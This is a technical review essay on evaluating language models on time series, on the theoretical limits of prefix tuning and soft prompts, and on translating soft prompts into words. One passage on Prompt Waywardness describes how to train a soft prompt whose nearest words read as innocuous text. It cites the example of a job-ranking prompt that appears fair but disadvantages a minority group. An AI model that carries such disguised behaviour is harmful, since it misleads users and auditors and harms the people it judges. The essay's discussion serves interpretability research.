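| Dataset | Classes | Training examples | Llama's written answers | Probe on random weights | Probe on Llama |
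|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop or laptop | 2 | 250 | 0.356 | 0.573 | 0.640 |
| Muscle disease | 3 | 267 | 0.175 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
| Human activity (HAD) | 12 | 34,779 | 0.033 | 0.369 | 0.406 |
| Human activity (HAR) | 6 | 7,352 | 0.111 | 0.592 | 0.723 |
| Right whale calls | 2 | 25,499 | 0.190 | 0.597 | 0.672 |
| Lightning and similar events | 7 | 70 | 0.036 | 0.436 | 0.223 |
| Average | | | 0.150 | 0.583 | 0.611 |

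The probe on Llama scores 0.461 higher than Llama's written answers, but a probe on an untrained network scores 0.433 higher than those same answers, so most of the gap does not require pretraining. The lightning dataset may understate the benefit of pretraining because it has only 70 training and 73 test examples. On the other five datasets, the probe on pretrained Llama scores 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the probe on the untrained network.

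The benefit of pretraining also depends heavily on the input. These are the average scores of the probes:

| Input | Random weights | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.572 | 0.547 | 0.579 | 0.633 |
| Image | 0.172 | 0.678 | 0.596 | 0.621 |
| Both | 0.583 | 0.597 | 0.631 | 0.672 |

(Some of these averages differ by up to about 0.02 from the averages of the individual dataset scores, which also explains the two figures for Llama with both inputs. The differences do not affect the comparison.)

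With digits alone, Llama does no better than its copy with random weights. The random copy can preserve a lot of information about the input because each digit has its own embedding. Its attention mixes these embeddings, so the last activation probably reflects roughly how often each digit occurs. That could be enough to tell a strong muscle signal from a weak one. Schumacher and colleagues likewise suggest that their probes may rely on simple cues such as the range of values or a steady trend.

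With images alone, the copy of Llama with random weights scores exactly the same as always choosing the most common class. Llama's 0.678 must therefore depend on pretraining, including that of its image encoder. But the control used only one set of random weights, in one architecture. An untrained image encoder may also destroy signal that another simple method would preserve, so the gap does not measure how much Llama understands about time series.

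### Labels that the prompt lacks

The probes also had an advantage over the prompts because they trained on between 70 and 34,779 labelled examples, while the model had to answer from the hints alone. A person might see that two kinds of underwater recording look different without knowing which kind contains a right whale. A probe learns that connection from the labels. Its success therefore shows that the classes can be separated, but the model may still be unable to match them to the right labels.

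Adding two labelled examples of each class to the prompt did not help. On a smaller sample of five datasets, the average score fell from 0.174 to 0.163 for Llama, from 0.340 to 0.321 for Mistral and from 0.290 to 0.280 for Qwen. But most of the probes were trained on far more than two examples per class. A fairer comparison would train the model to write its answers, with the same labelled examples as the probe for training data.

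Training can improve written answers. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% on TimeSeriesExam when prompted with plots of the series. Zisling and colleagues added a second image encoder, trained the system on captions and questions about series, and adapted the language model with LoRA, which raised the score to 89.9%. Much of the gain may be new ability rather than ability the prompt had failed to bring out, especially since some of the training series came from a modified version of the benchmark's own generator.

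### Rewording, repetition and reasoning

If a prompt fails because of its wording, a paraphrase should sometimes succeed. Schumacher and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write ten paraphrases of each prompt and tested them on five of the datasets. The best and worst paraphrases differed by 0.088 in F1 on average. On the muscle data with digits, F1 ranged from 0.167 to 0.395, so a comparison of two models could easily depend on the wording.

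However, differences in wording do not explain the gap between prompts and probes, because even the best of the ten versions averaged only 0.223, slightly below random guessing on the same datasets. Consistent scores across versions are not necessarily a good sign either. With images of the muscle data, all ten versions scored exactly 0.167, the score a model would get by always choosing the most common class.

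Repeating the same prompt helped little. On average, a single answer was correct 29.1% of the time, and at least one of twenty answers was correct 34.0% of the time. Twenty random guesses would include the right class far more often, even with twelve classes. The model was therefore mostly repeating the same wrong answers, although the sampling settings may have contributed.

On some datasets, the models seem to have given one answer to almost everything. Llama and Mistral both scored 0.190 on the whale recordings with digits and images, which matches the score for reporting a whale every time. The models might still assign a higher probability to "whale" when a whale is present, but the study scored only the written answer, so it could have missed this.

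Asking these models to reason step by step had no consistent effect. It raised Llama's score from 0.174 to 0.220, lowered Mistral's from 0.340 to 0.296 and left Qwen's almost unchanged. By contrast, *MMTS-BENCH* (Yin, Liu and Nan, 2026) found that step-by-step reasoning substantially improved performance on a range of time series questions.

The clearest case comes from Yu and colleagues, who ran the same models on the same TSRBench questions at low and high reasoning effort. With high effort, GPT-5-mini's overall score rose from 46.9% to 54.1%. On questions about which river sensors influence which others, its score rose from 36.3% to 69.0%, and o4-mini's rose from 38.0% to 66.3%. The low scores clearly underestimated what these models could do. But on problems that required choosing the best procedure by calculation, high effort lowered GPT-5-mini's score from 29.7% to 24.3%.

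### What a score can establish

A low score shows that a model fails with a particular wording, input format and amount of reasoning. The score is the right measure for someone who plans to use that prompt. It is evidence that the model lacks the ability only if other reasonable attempts, including training the model, also fail. Merrill and colleagues tested this in part by training four systems that combined a language model with an encoder for sound, images or time series. On scenarios from new fields, these systems chose the right description between 23.5% and 26.1% of the time, no better than chance. This is stronger evidence about those early systems than a failed prompt would be, but it does not apply to later models.

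A high score needs checking too, because the model may not have used the series to answer. *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems built to answer questions about time series. On pattern recognition, one of them, ChatTS, scored 59.9% with the series and 59.2% without it. Removing the series changed 30.5% of its answers, but about as many became right as became wrong. Replacing the series with a flat line reduced accuracy to 23.8%. ChatTS therefore responds to the series, but having the correct one barely improves its score on this task over having none.

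A good probe result does not prove a hidden ability either, because information can be decodable without affecting the answer, as with graph tokens. Schumacher and colleagues accept this limit and make no causal claims about how the models reach their answers. Their results show that class information remains in the activations, much of it even in an untrained network. They did not test whether changing that information would change the written answers.

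## What can a learned prompt change in a frozen model?

Rewording a prompt by hand tries only a few of the possible inputs. Soft prompting and prefix tuning use gradient descent to search more widely, so if they also fail, perhaps no prompt could have worked. Several groups have proved theorems about what a prompt can do while the model's weights stay fixed. Some show that a prompt can produce almost any behaviour, and others show that it cannot fit even two examples. These results are compatible because they are about different models.

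### A prefix in one layer of attention

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, calculated what a prefix does inside a single attention layer. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of content token $j$ for position $i$. The attention weights are then

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}$$

A prefix token with score $s_{i0}$ adds one term to the denominator and leaves the numerators alone. If the prefix takes a share $\alpha_i$ of the attention, the new weights are

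$$A'_{ij}=(1-\alpha_i)A_{ij},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_{i0}}}{e^{s_{i0}}+\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}$$

All the content weights shrink by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. The layer's output is the weighted average of the values, so it changes from $t_i$ to

$$t'_i=(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i+\alpha_i v_0$$

where $v_0$ is the prefix token's value. The prefix shrinks the original output and adds a vector that always points in the same direction.

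For example, suppose an attention head looks at three patches of a sensor series, and a trained prefix token scores as strongly as all three together:

| | Quiet night | Morning rise | Spike | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential of the score | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Weight without the prefix | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |
| Weight with the prefix | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Value | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (4, 4) | (0, 6) |

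Without the prefix, the output is (1.6, 1.0). With it, the output is half of that plus half of (0, 6), which gives (0.8, 3.5). The prefix changes the output a lot, but the quiet night still gets six times as much attention as the spike. No prefix could make this head give more attention to the spike than to the quiet night, even if a forecast depended on it. Fine-tuning could, because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

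With several prefix tokens, the added vector can vary with the query, because different positions can divide their attention differently among the prefix tokens. But in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, this division hardly changed between inputs. They suspect this is because each prefix vector has to both attract attention and set the direction of the added vector.

The formula partly supports comparing prompts to adapters, because both add a vector to the model's activations. But an adapter computes its vector from the content, while a single prefix token always adds the same vector and the content changes only its scale. The formula also applies to text prompts and soft prompts placed before the data, but only in the first attention layer, where the prompt has not yet changed the content tokens.

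### Old skills and new ones

In one experiment, Petrov and colleagues pretrained a small transformer, with one layer and one head, to sort ten digits into ascending order. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but training a one-token prefix instead gave 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

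A second model, with four heads, learned four tasks: sorting numbers in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each number, and adding two to each number. Nothing in the input showed which task to do, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. A one-token prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to 90–98%. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the attention heads prepare all four answers in parallel and that the prefix's constant vector selects one. In their plots, the activations for the four tasks formed separate clusters only when a prefix was present.

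The third model had 40 layers and the same four pretraining tasks. With a learned prefix of 12 tokens, it could sort numbers in ascending order and then add one to each, a combination of two pretraining tasks, with 93% accuracy. Its accuracy was only 1% on a new task, replacing each number with how often it occurs, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. A transformer needs only two layers to solve this task. In a four-layer version of the model, LoRA reached 92% and a prefix with exactly as many parameters reached 0%, so the number of trained parameters does not explain the failure.

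The last result is an experimental finding about toy models and does not follow from the formula for one layer. A suitable prefix might exist that gradient descent did not find. But Shirai and colleagues' graph experiments show a similar difference in a real language model, where LoRA adapted the model to a new question about cycles far better than a soft prompt did.

### Why more layers weaken the limit

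A prefix can change the attention ratios in the next layer because that layer receives the altered outputs. Suppose the second layer scores two positions by the dot product of their first-layer outputs. If the querying position has output (2, 0), token A has (1, 0) and token B has (0, 1), the scores are 2 for A and 0 for B. After the softmax, A gets about 7.4 times as much attention as B.

Now suppose a first-layer prefix receives half the attention at every position, with the value (0, 6) as before. The three outputs become (1, 3), (0.5, 3) and (0, 3.5). The scores become 9.5 for A and 10.5 for B, so B, which previously got less attention than A, now gets about 2.7 times as much.

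Petrov and colleagues give the general form. If $\mu$ is the prefix's value and $H$ combines the second layer's query and key matrices, the new score is, up to a constant factor,

$$\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\mu^{\top}H\mu+\alpha_j(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i^{\top}H\mu+\alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,\mu^{\top}Ht_j+(1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\,t_i^{\top}Ht_j$$

The third term caused the reversal. It raises the score of any token whose output matches the prefix's vector, regardless of which position is attending. Only the last term matches the content of one position with the content of another. The prefix can scale that term but cannot change the rule in $H$, which fine-tuning can change. This calculation leaves out the feed-forward networks between attention layers, which can turn a constant vector into more complicated effects.

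### Is attention the real weakness?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, argue that fixed attention patterns do not explain why prefix tuning does badly on modern language models. They trained prefixes on real models, removed the prefix positions from the attention weights and rescaled the rest. The attention pattern over the ordinary tokens had clearly changed.

This does not refute the one-layer formula, since Petrov and colleagues had already shown that later layers can change. The evidence is also thin. The attention maps come from the final layer and from one example in each of two datasets. A second measurement compared activations in layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B with and without a prefix. Their similarity, where 1 means no change, was 0.88 with 16 prefix tokens and 0.80 with 64, compared with 0.998 for LoRA. Wang, Chen and colleagues treat this similarity as a close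 approximation of changes in attention, but activations can change even if attention does not, because the prefix also adds its own value vectors.

They attribute the weakness to the share $\alpha$ instead. The prefix and the input share one softmax, so more attention to the prefix means less to the input. In the sensor example, the prefix took half the attention when the input had three patches. With 300 patches of the same average strength, it would take only about 1%. With three patches and ten such prefix tokens, the prefix would take 91%, leaving 9% for the data. Training can adjust a prefix's strength, but a strength that suits short inputs may not suit long ones.

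Their remedy, which gives the paper its name, moves the prefix out of the softmax. The layer's output becomes

$$t_i+\phi(q_i)^{\top}M$$

where $q_i$ is the query, $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $M$ is a trained matrix. The original output no longer shrinks, and the added vector depends on the query. They trained each method on one example per class and measured accuracy:

| Task | Model | Prefix tuning | LoRA | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
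|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in comments | Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 36.2% | 45.2% |
| Emotions in comments | Qwen2.5 3B | 21.2% | 26.8% | 37.3% |
| Topics of Wikipedia abstracts | Llama 2 7B | 61.3% | 90.1% | 92.7% |
| Topics of Wikipedia abstracts | Qwen2.5 3B | 82.0% | 89.5% | 96.9% |
| Questions about dates | Llama 2 7B | 21.3% | 67.4% | 71.2% |
| Questions about dates | Qwen2.5 3B | 52.0% | 61.4% | 76.6% |

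The new method has large gains over prefix tuning, but it both removes the competition for attention and replaces the list of prefix tokens with a more flexible matrix. Testing the first change alone would show whether that competition was the main problem. The method is also closer to an adapter than to a prompt, since it no longer adds any tokens.

### A transformer built to be prompted

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, proved one theorem in favour of prompts and one against. The first concerns functions that turn one sequence of vectors into another without changing too abruptly. For some fixed number $L$, moving the input by a distance $D$ moves the output by at most $L$ times $D$. For any $L$ and any permitted error $\varepsilon$, there is a single transformer $g$ such that every function $f$ of this kind has a soft prompt $P$ with

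$$\left(\int \lVert g([P,X])-f(X)\rVert_p^p\,dX\right)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon$$

The integral adds up the error over all inputs $X$ with entries between 0 and 1, and $p$ can be any finite number that is at least 1.

The proof rounds inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions, and then numbers these functions. If the input and output are each one number and the grid spacing is 0.1, there are 10 inputs with 10 possible outputs each, so there are $10^{10}$ functions. If the input and output are each two numbers, there are $10^{200}$. The transformer's weights contain all of these functions, and the prompt gives the number of the one to use.

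The theorem can hold despite the limits on attention because the prompt selects a function that is already in the weights. But the construction relies on weights designed for this purpose after $L$ and $\varepsilon$ are chosen, and on as many layers as it needs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a prompt can do the same in a model trained on text.

### Two examples that no prompt can fit

For the second theorem, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues take a given one-layer transformer and construct two examples, $(x_1,x_0)$ and $(x_2,x_0)$, that end in the same token but require different outputs at that token. No prompt of any length can make the transformer produce both outputs exactly.

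The query at $x_0$ is the same in both examples, so the prompt contributes the same vector to both, though in different proportions. In a simplified version without the feed-forward network, suppose the original outputs are (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the targets are (−1, 0) and (1, 1). The first output has to move left and the second right, but a prompt pulls both towards a single point, which cannot be both to the left and to the right of them. Adding prompt tokens can move that point or strengthen the pull, but both outputs are still pulled towards the same point.

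The full theorem has several assumptions:

- The feed-forward network can produce the target outputs.
- The query, key and value matrices have full rank, so they do not discard any dimension.
- The two examples remain distinguishable after attention.
- The vectors have enough dimensions for the construction. Four are enough if the feed-forward network is invertible.

The restriction to one layer limits the result more than these mild conditions do. For deeper networks, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues prove a limit only if no layer amplifies differences between inputs too much, a condition that also restricts the size of the prompt vectors. When they trained a soft prompt for Llama 7B, the prompt vectors kept growing until the error levelled off, so real prompts may not meet that condition.

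They also tested the one-layer theorem with ten-dimensional vectors. Adding prompt tokens beyond a certain length stopped reducing the error on such pairs, while LoRA on the feed-forward network reduced it to less than $10^{-10}$. They also prove that fitting $n$ examples can take at least $n$ prompt tokens. This does not show that LoRA needs fewer parameters, because it may need a similar number in the worst case.

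### From designed weights to random ones

Petrov and colleagues later reduced the requirements for the universal transformer, proving in 2024 that one attention head is enough, with depth proportional to sequence length. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a survey that covers this result, cautions that training may not find a suitable prefix even when one exists.

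The prompts in such proofs can also be absurdly long. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) shows that a construction published the same year by Hu and colleagues would need a prompt longer than $10^{10^{640}}$ to memorise two pairs of sequences of length two. The paper also proves that, for any transformer, however deep, the number of input-output pairs that a prompt can make it memorise grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. Past a certain number of pairs, which depends on the weights and the size of the largest permitted vector, the share of possible answers that a prompt can produce falls exponentially, and a longer prompt does not help.

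Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, did away with designed weights. Their network has one attention layer with random, untrained weights. It receives a soft prompt followed by a single input token $x$. To approximate a function, they take $n$ points $x_i$ with known values $y_i$ and solve a set of linear equations for each prompt vector. The output is then close to

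$$\frac{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}\,y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}}$$

This is an average of the known values in which the points nearest to $x$ count most, and $h$ sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. The equations have a solution for almost every random choice of weights if the vectors have enough dimensions.

The construction is consistent with the earlier limits because its input is a single token, so there are no attention ratios among content tokens to preserve. The prompt receives nearly all the attention, and the input affects the result only through its query, which determines how that attention is split among the prompt tokens. Petrov and colleagues found that their trained prefixes barely used this mechanism.

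The number of prompt tokens needed to reduce error rises steeply with the number of dimensions in which the input really varies. If the function satisfies the condition with a fixed $L$, reducing squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as many tokens in one dimension and about a million times as many in ten, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Prompts made of real words have tighter limits than soft prompts. With a vocabulary of 10 tokens, a one-token prompt can produce at most 10 behaviours, but there are $10^{10}$ ways to assign an output token to each input token. Petrov and colleagues built a transformer in which one soft vector can select any of them. In Llama 7B, using each of the 32,000 vocabulary tokens as a one-token prompt gave 24,426 different completions, while a partial search over one soft vector found 46,812.

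*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with high probability, a text prompt much shorter than the task helps little. A much longer one makes the model give the same answer to all questions that have the same length and end in the same token. Prompts whose length is proportional to the task avoid both problems. This resembles the trade-off in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, though the proofs concern text prompts.

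### One coin or two

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor. It starts with probabilities, learned in pretraining, for what might have produced a sequence, and updates them with each token. In this account, a text prompt is extra evidence.

Their example is a model trained on sequences of coin flips. Each sequence comes from a different coin, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, the best prediction for the next flip is

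$$P(\text{heads})=\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

A prompt of flips can turn a model that predicts coin flips into a good predictor for one particular coin. For a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, the prompt can contain 1,000 flips with 200 heads. The model then gives heads a probability of 201/1002, or about 0.20, and a few new flips hardly change it. If the prompt has only six flips, one of them heads, the probability is 0.25 and a few new flips change it much more.

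The second target is a mixture. Someone picks one of two coins at random, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, and flips it repeatedly. The best predictor has to work out which coin it is and ignore every bias in between. The table compares its probability of heads with those of the predictor trained on every bias:

| Flips seen | Best for two coins | Every bias, no prompt | Every bias, prompt of 3 heads and 3 tails |
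|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 10 heads | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 5 heads, 5 tails, then 1 head | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The last row shows the difference most clearly. After five heads and five tails, the two-coin predictor favors neither coin, so the next head changes its prediction a lot. The other predictor has become more confident that the coin is fair, although neither of the two coins is fair.

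No other prompt of coin flips fixes this. The mixture needs two separate peaks, but beliefs that start out uniform have a single peak after any sequence of flips, and that peak narrows as evidence accumulates. Genewein and colleagues note exceptions that depend on pretraining. For example, if the model had been pretrained on only two kinds of coin, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails could leave both possibilities open.

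The experiments tested the theory on a small transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of sequence network. For the single coin, a soft prompt of six vectors reached the best possible performance, while none of the 64 possible sequences of six flips did. For the two-coin mixture, soft prompts helped, but no prompt or prefix reached the optimum, even with 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning reached it in both networks, and LoRA reached it in the transformer. The Bayesian proof does not cover soft prompts, because their vectors do not correspond to any sequence of flips, so their failure on two coins is an experimental result.

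A soft prompt also made an untrained transformer predict almost optimally, both for the two-coin mixture and for coins of every bias. The transformer's predictions quickly got worse beyond the 50 flips used in tuning, and the same method had little effect on an untrained LSTM. The transformer result complicates Petrov and colleagues' suggestion that prefix tuning can show which skills a model has, because a successful soft prompt may draw on pretraining or use a flexibility that even an untrained transformer has. Probes can similarly succeed on random weights.

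### Series and graphs in a model trained on text

None of these theorems or small experiments uses sensor readings or real graphs, so we can only infer how they apply to such data. For example, the limit on attention ratios assumes that the content tokens stay the same. Systems such as Time-LLM train an input layer as well as using a prompt, and that layer changes the tokens, so it can change which patches the model attends to. If the trained layers already direct attention in this way, that would help explain why random text did about as well as a designed prompt, but the forecasting studies did not test this.

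Task switching, as in Petrov and colleagues' four-task model, may also explain why a constant token matches G-Retriever. The token could select the right kind of answer while the serialised graph supplies the facts. Nobody has checked whether it works this way.

The two-example theorem assumes one prompt for all inputs, as with a static prompt or an ordinary soft prompt. It doesn't apply to sample-specific text, because two series that end in the same reading can have different text in front of them. This fits the bike-rental results, where correct dates helped the larger model and a static description did not, although the dates also added information, which could explain the gain.

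It is harder to tell which tasks are new to a large language model. Its training text contains tables, logs, program code and lists of numbers, so it may already have skills that apply to a column of readings. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the pretraining distribution of the largest models well enough to make this distinction.

Language may also avoid the two-coin problem, because a sentence can state that "the bias is either 0.2 or 0.8", which no sequence of flips can express. A model may have learned from text how to make predictions from such a description. If so, telling a language model that a pump runs at either 20% or 80% of capacity could work where example readings would not, provided the model can turn the sentence into numbers.

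## Can a learned prompt be translated into words?

The theorems about soft prompts set limits on what a prompt can do in a frozen model, but they can't be used to work out what a particular prompt has learned. The prompt's vectors go where word embeddings would, so one might try to read them as words. A reliable translation would let people check a prompt for unwanted shortcuts or reuse it as ordinary text in another model.

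### The nearest word

The obvious method is to translate each learned vector into the token in the model's vocabulary whose embedding is closest to it. Suppose a tiny vocabulary has "rise" at (1, 0, 0) and "fall" at (0, 1, 0). A learned vector of (0.9, 0.2, 0) is much closer to "rise" than to "fall", so its translation is "rise".

Lester and colleagues tried this on their own soft prompts, measuring closeness by cosine similarity. The five words nearest to a vector usually had related meanings. When they started a vector at the embedding of a class label, that label was often still among its nearest words after training. Labels also turned up near vectors that had started elsewhere, so the starting point can't explain every case. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, about a fifth of which concern nature or science, the nearest words often included "science", "technology"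 and "engineering". But the words in a prompt made little sense when read in order, and in long prompts several vectors often had the same nearest words.

More recent evidence suggests that a vector's nearest word mostly reflects where training started. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained soft prompts of 256 vectors to make a frozen model imitate a version of itself trained with reinforcement learning. In six models, 84% to 100% of the vectors still had their starting token as the nearest word. Yet in five of the six, the vectors had moved far from that token, with a median cosine similarity to it of only 0.25 to 0.34.

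This can happen because an embedding has thousands of dimensions, so a vector can move a long way without getting closer to any other word. In the small example, suppose training moves a vector from "rise" to (1, 0, 3). Its cosine with "rise" is now $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32, and its cosine with "fall" is 0. The method still translates it as "rise", although training changed only the third dimension, where both words are zero.

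### A prompt that can read as almost anything

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that a trainer can choose the nearest words almost freely. They started a soft prompt at the embeddings of an unrelated text, then trained it on a task while pulling it back towards that text. The training minimised

$$\ell(p)+\gamma\,\frac{\lVert p-E_t\rVert^2}{L}$$

where $p$ is the soft prompt, $\ell(p)$ is its error on the task, $E_t$ contains the embeddings of the target text and $L$ is the number of tokens. The weight $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull. At 0 this is ordinary prompt tuning, and most of the experiments used 0.01.

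The model was GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. Of the 62 target texts, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection. For comparison, Khashabi and colleagues trained ordinary soft prompts of the same length from the same starting texts. In the table, a word overlap of 100% means the nearest words reproduce the target text, ignoring punctuation and articles.

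| Task | Ordinary soft prompt | Prompt pulled towards a text | Word overlap with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, two grades) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five grades) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| AG News (topics) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| TREC (types of question) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

The pull reduces accuracy by a relative 1.4% on average, and by no more than 2% except on TREC, where the drop is 2.3%. One prompt graded film reviews with 50.5% accuracy while its nearest words formed a line of C++ code that keeps a number within a range.

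Where the overlap is imperfect, the stray words sometimes reveal the task. In several of the published examples for SST-5, the stray word "terrible", which is one of the five grades, appears in the target text. But prompts that matched their text perfectly did nearly as well, so the nearest words need not contain any trace of the task.

Short prompts are harder to match to a target text. With target texts of four words, the overlap stayed below 60%, but with 14 words or more it was nearly perfect and accuracy fell only slightly. The loss in accuracy also shrank as models grew. On SST-2 it was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and 0.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the largest model Khashabi and colleagues tested.

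They also pulled prompts towards correct descriptions of the tasks. This lowered accuracy by a relative 1.6% on average, about as much as pulling them towards irrelevant texts. The result shows only that the words nearest to a soft prompt need not describe its task. Their conclusion that soft prompts "don't relate to the task being solved" goes too far, because the vectors must contain some information about the task to solve it.

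Their explanation is that infinitely many vectors around each word's embedding translate to that word, and the many layers above the input can turn small differences between those vectors into large differences in behaviour. They prove the first part for almost any nearest-word method. The second is an intuition, though it fits the finding that prompts are easier to disguise in larger models.

Khashabi and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this. A company might sell a soft prompt for ranking job applicants and show customers that its nearest words describe a fair ranking, even though the prompt disadvantages a minority group. A few test cases might not reveal the problem. They also warn that when researchers use gradient descent to search for prompts that are both accurate and readable, they can find vectors that satisfy both goals even though the nearest words have nothing to do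 with the task.

These experiments show that misleading translations are easy to make, but not that ordinary training produces them, since Khashabi and colleagues added the pull on purpose. Zhang and colleagues' results are more relevant to ordinary training and suggest that the nearest words are usually uninformative.

### Using the nearest words as a prompt

If the nearest words capture what the vectors do, they should work in place of the vectors. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tests this on soft prompts of one to three vectors that help a vision-language model find objects in images. Across nine datasets, the average detection score was 8.9 without a soft prompt, 13.1 with the trained vectors and 9.9 with their nearest text tokens.

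The nearest tokens therefore kept about a quarter of the gain. The paper reports a third, but that figure excludes the datasets where the tokens did not beat the baseline. The vectors all started at the token for a space, and their nearest tokens stayed close to it, so they are hard to read as a message. A run with untrained spaces in the same positions would show whether the extra tokens alone explain the gain.

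### Rewarding readable prompts

Another approach is to train prompts to be readable. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out two criteria for this. A prompt is faithful if its nearest words capture what the vectors do, and scrutable if a person can understand those words.

They propose three measures of faithfulness: the distance between the vectors and the nearest embeddings, the change in the model's outputs when the words replace the vectors, and the change in task performance. Prompt waywardness shows that distance is a poor measure, because training can pull a prompt close to a text that describes something other than the prompt's task. The other two measures would detect this mismatch.

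For scrutability they use perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, in this case GPT-2 XL:

$$\mathrm{Perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that GPT-2 XL gives to each word $w_i$ after the words before it. Predictable text has low perplexity.

Patel and colleagues tried two methods whose prompts consist of real tokens, so there are no hidden vectors whose meaning could differ from the text. The first, PEZ, keeps a vector for each position, computes the error using the token nearest to that vector, and uses the result to adjust the vector. On BoolQ, with a small T5 model, PEZ scored 38%, the same as no prompt, while an ordinary soft prompt scored 62%. Patel and colleagues therefore did not go on to add perplexity to PEZ.

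Those two scores add up to 100%, as they would if the model always gave one answer without the soft prompt and always gave the other with it. The nearest words fit this explanation, since "yes" appears repeatedly among mostly Romanian words in the published soft prompts of 100 vectors. They may be a real clue here, although they look like gibberish.

The second method, RLPrompt, trains a small network by reinforcement learning to write prompts that raise accuracy. Patel and colleagues added a reward for low perplexity. These are the results for five-word prompts on SST-2, with DistilGPT2 as the model:

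| What the training rewards | Accuracy | Sample prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81% | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| Accuracy and low perplexity | 71% | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| Low perplexity | 50% | Site Style Set Style : |

The experiment shows a trade-off between accuracy and perplexity. This doesn't fully support the fundamental trade-off between interpretability and performance that Patel and colleagues describe, and they acknowledge that perplexity may be a poor stand-in for readability. Lower perplexity did not make the prompts understandable. With 15 words, rewarding only low perplexity led to "Options" followed by "Info" over and over, because repetition is easy to predict. In the last row, nothing rewarded accuracy, so a chance-level score is unsurprising.

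The first row also shows that a prompt can consist entirely of real words and work fairly well without revealing its task. Nobody could guess from this one that the task is to judge film reviews.

### Asking the model to describe the prompt

The nearest-word method reads each vector separately, before the model has processed any of them. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, instead have the model describe the whole prompt. Their method, called InSPEcT, has four steps:

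1. Run the soft prompt through the frozen model and save the activations at its positions in one chosen layer.
2. Write a second prompt that lists descriptions of other tasks, such as sorting emails into spam and not spam. End it with a row of x's, one for each vector in the soft prompt.
3. Run the model on the second prompt and, at a chosen layer, replace the activations at the x's with the saved ones.
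4. Let the model continue the text. If the saved activations work like a task description, the model should write out that description next.

Ramati and colleagues tested soft prompts of 7 to 56 vectors on chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. One description of a soft prompt for AG News was "Identify the topic of this article: technology, business, sports, world", which names all four topics. The best descriptions named every class label and had a word overlap of 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1 with reference descriptions. Others were much less clear, and the researchers left TREC out of the results, where both the soft prompts and their descriptions were poor.

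The descriptions improved as training made a soft prompt more accurate. Guessing alone would not produce this improvement, though a model that has just read a list of classification tasks might guess "positive or negative" whatever the activations contain. Longer soft prompts also led to better descriptions.

A description can still omit things that the soft prompt has learned. For SST-5, the model's descriptions often named only "good", "bad" and "neutral". Ramati and colleagues suggest that the soft prompts may not capture the extreme grades, which would explain their accuracy of 50% to 60%. But with these same soft prompts, the model answered "terrible" for 43% of the terrible reviews, so the prompts clearly supported a label that the descriptions left out.

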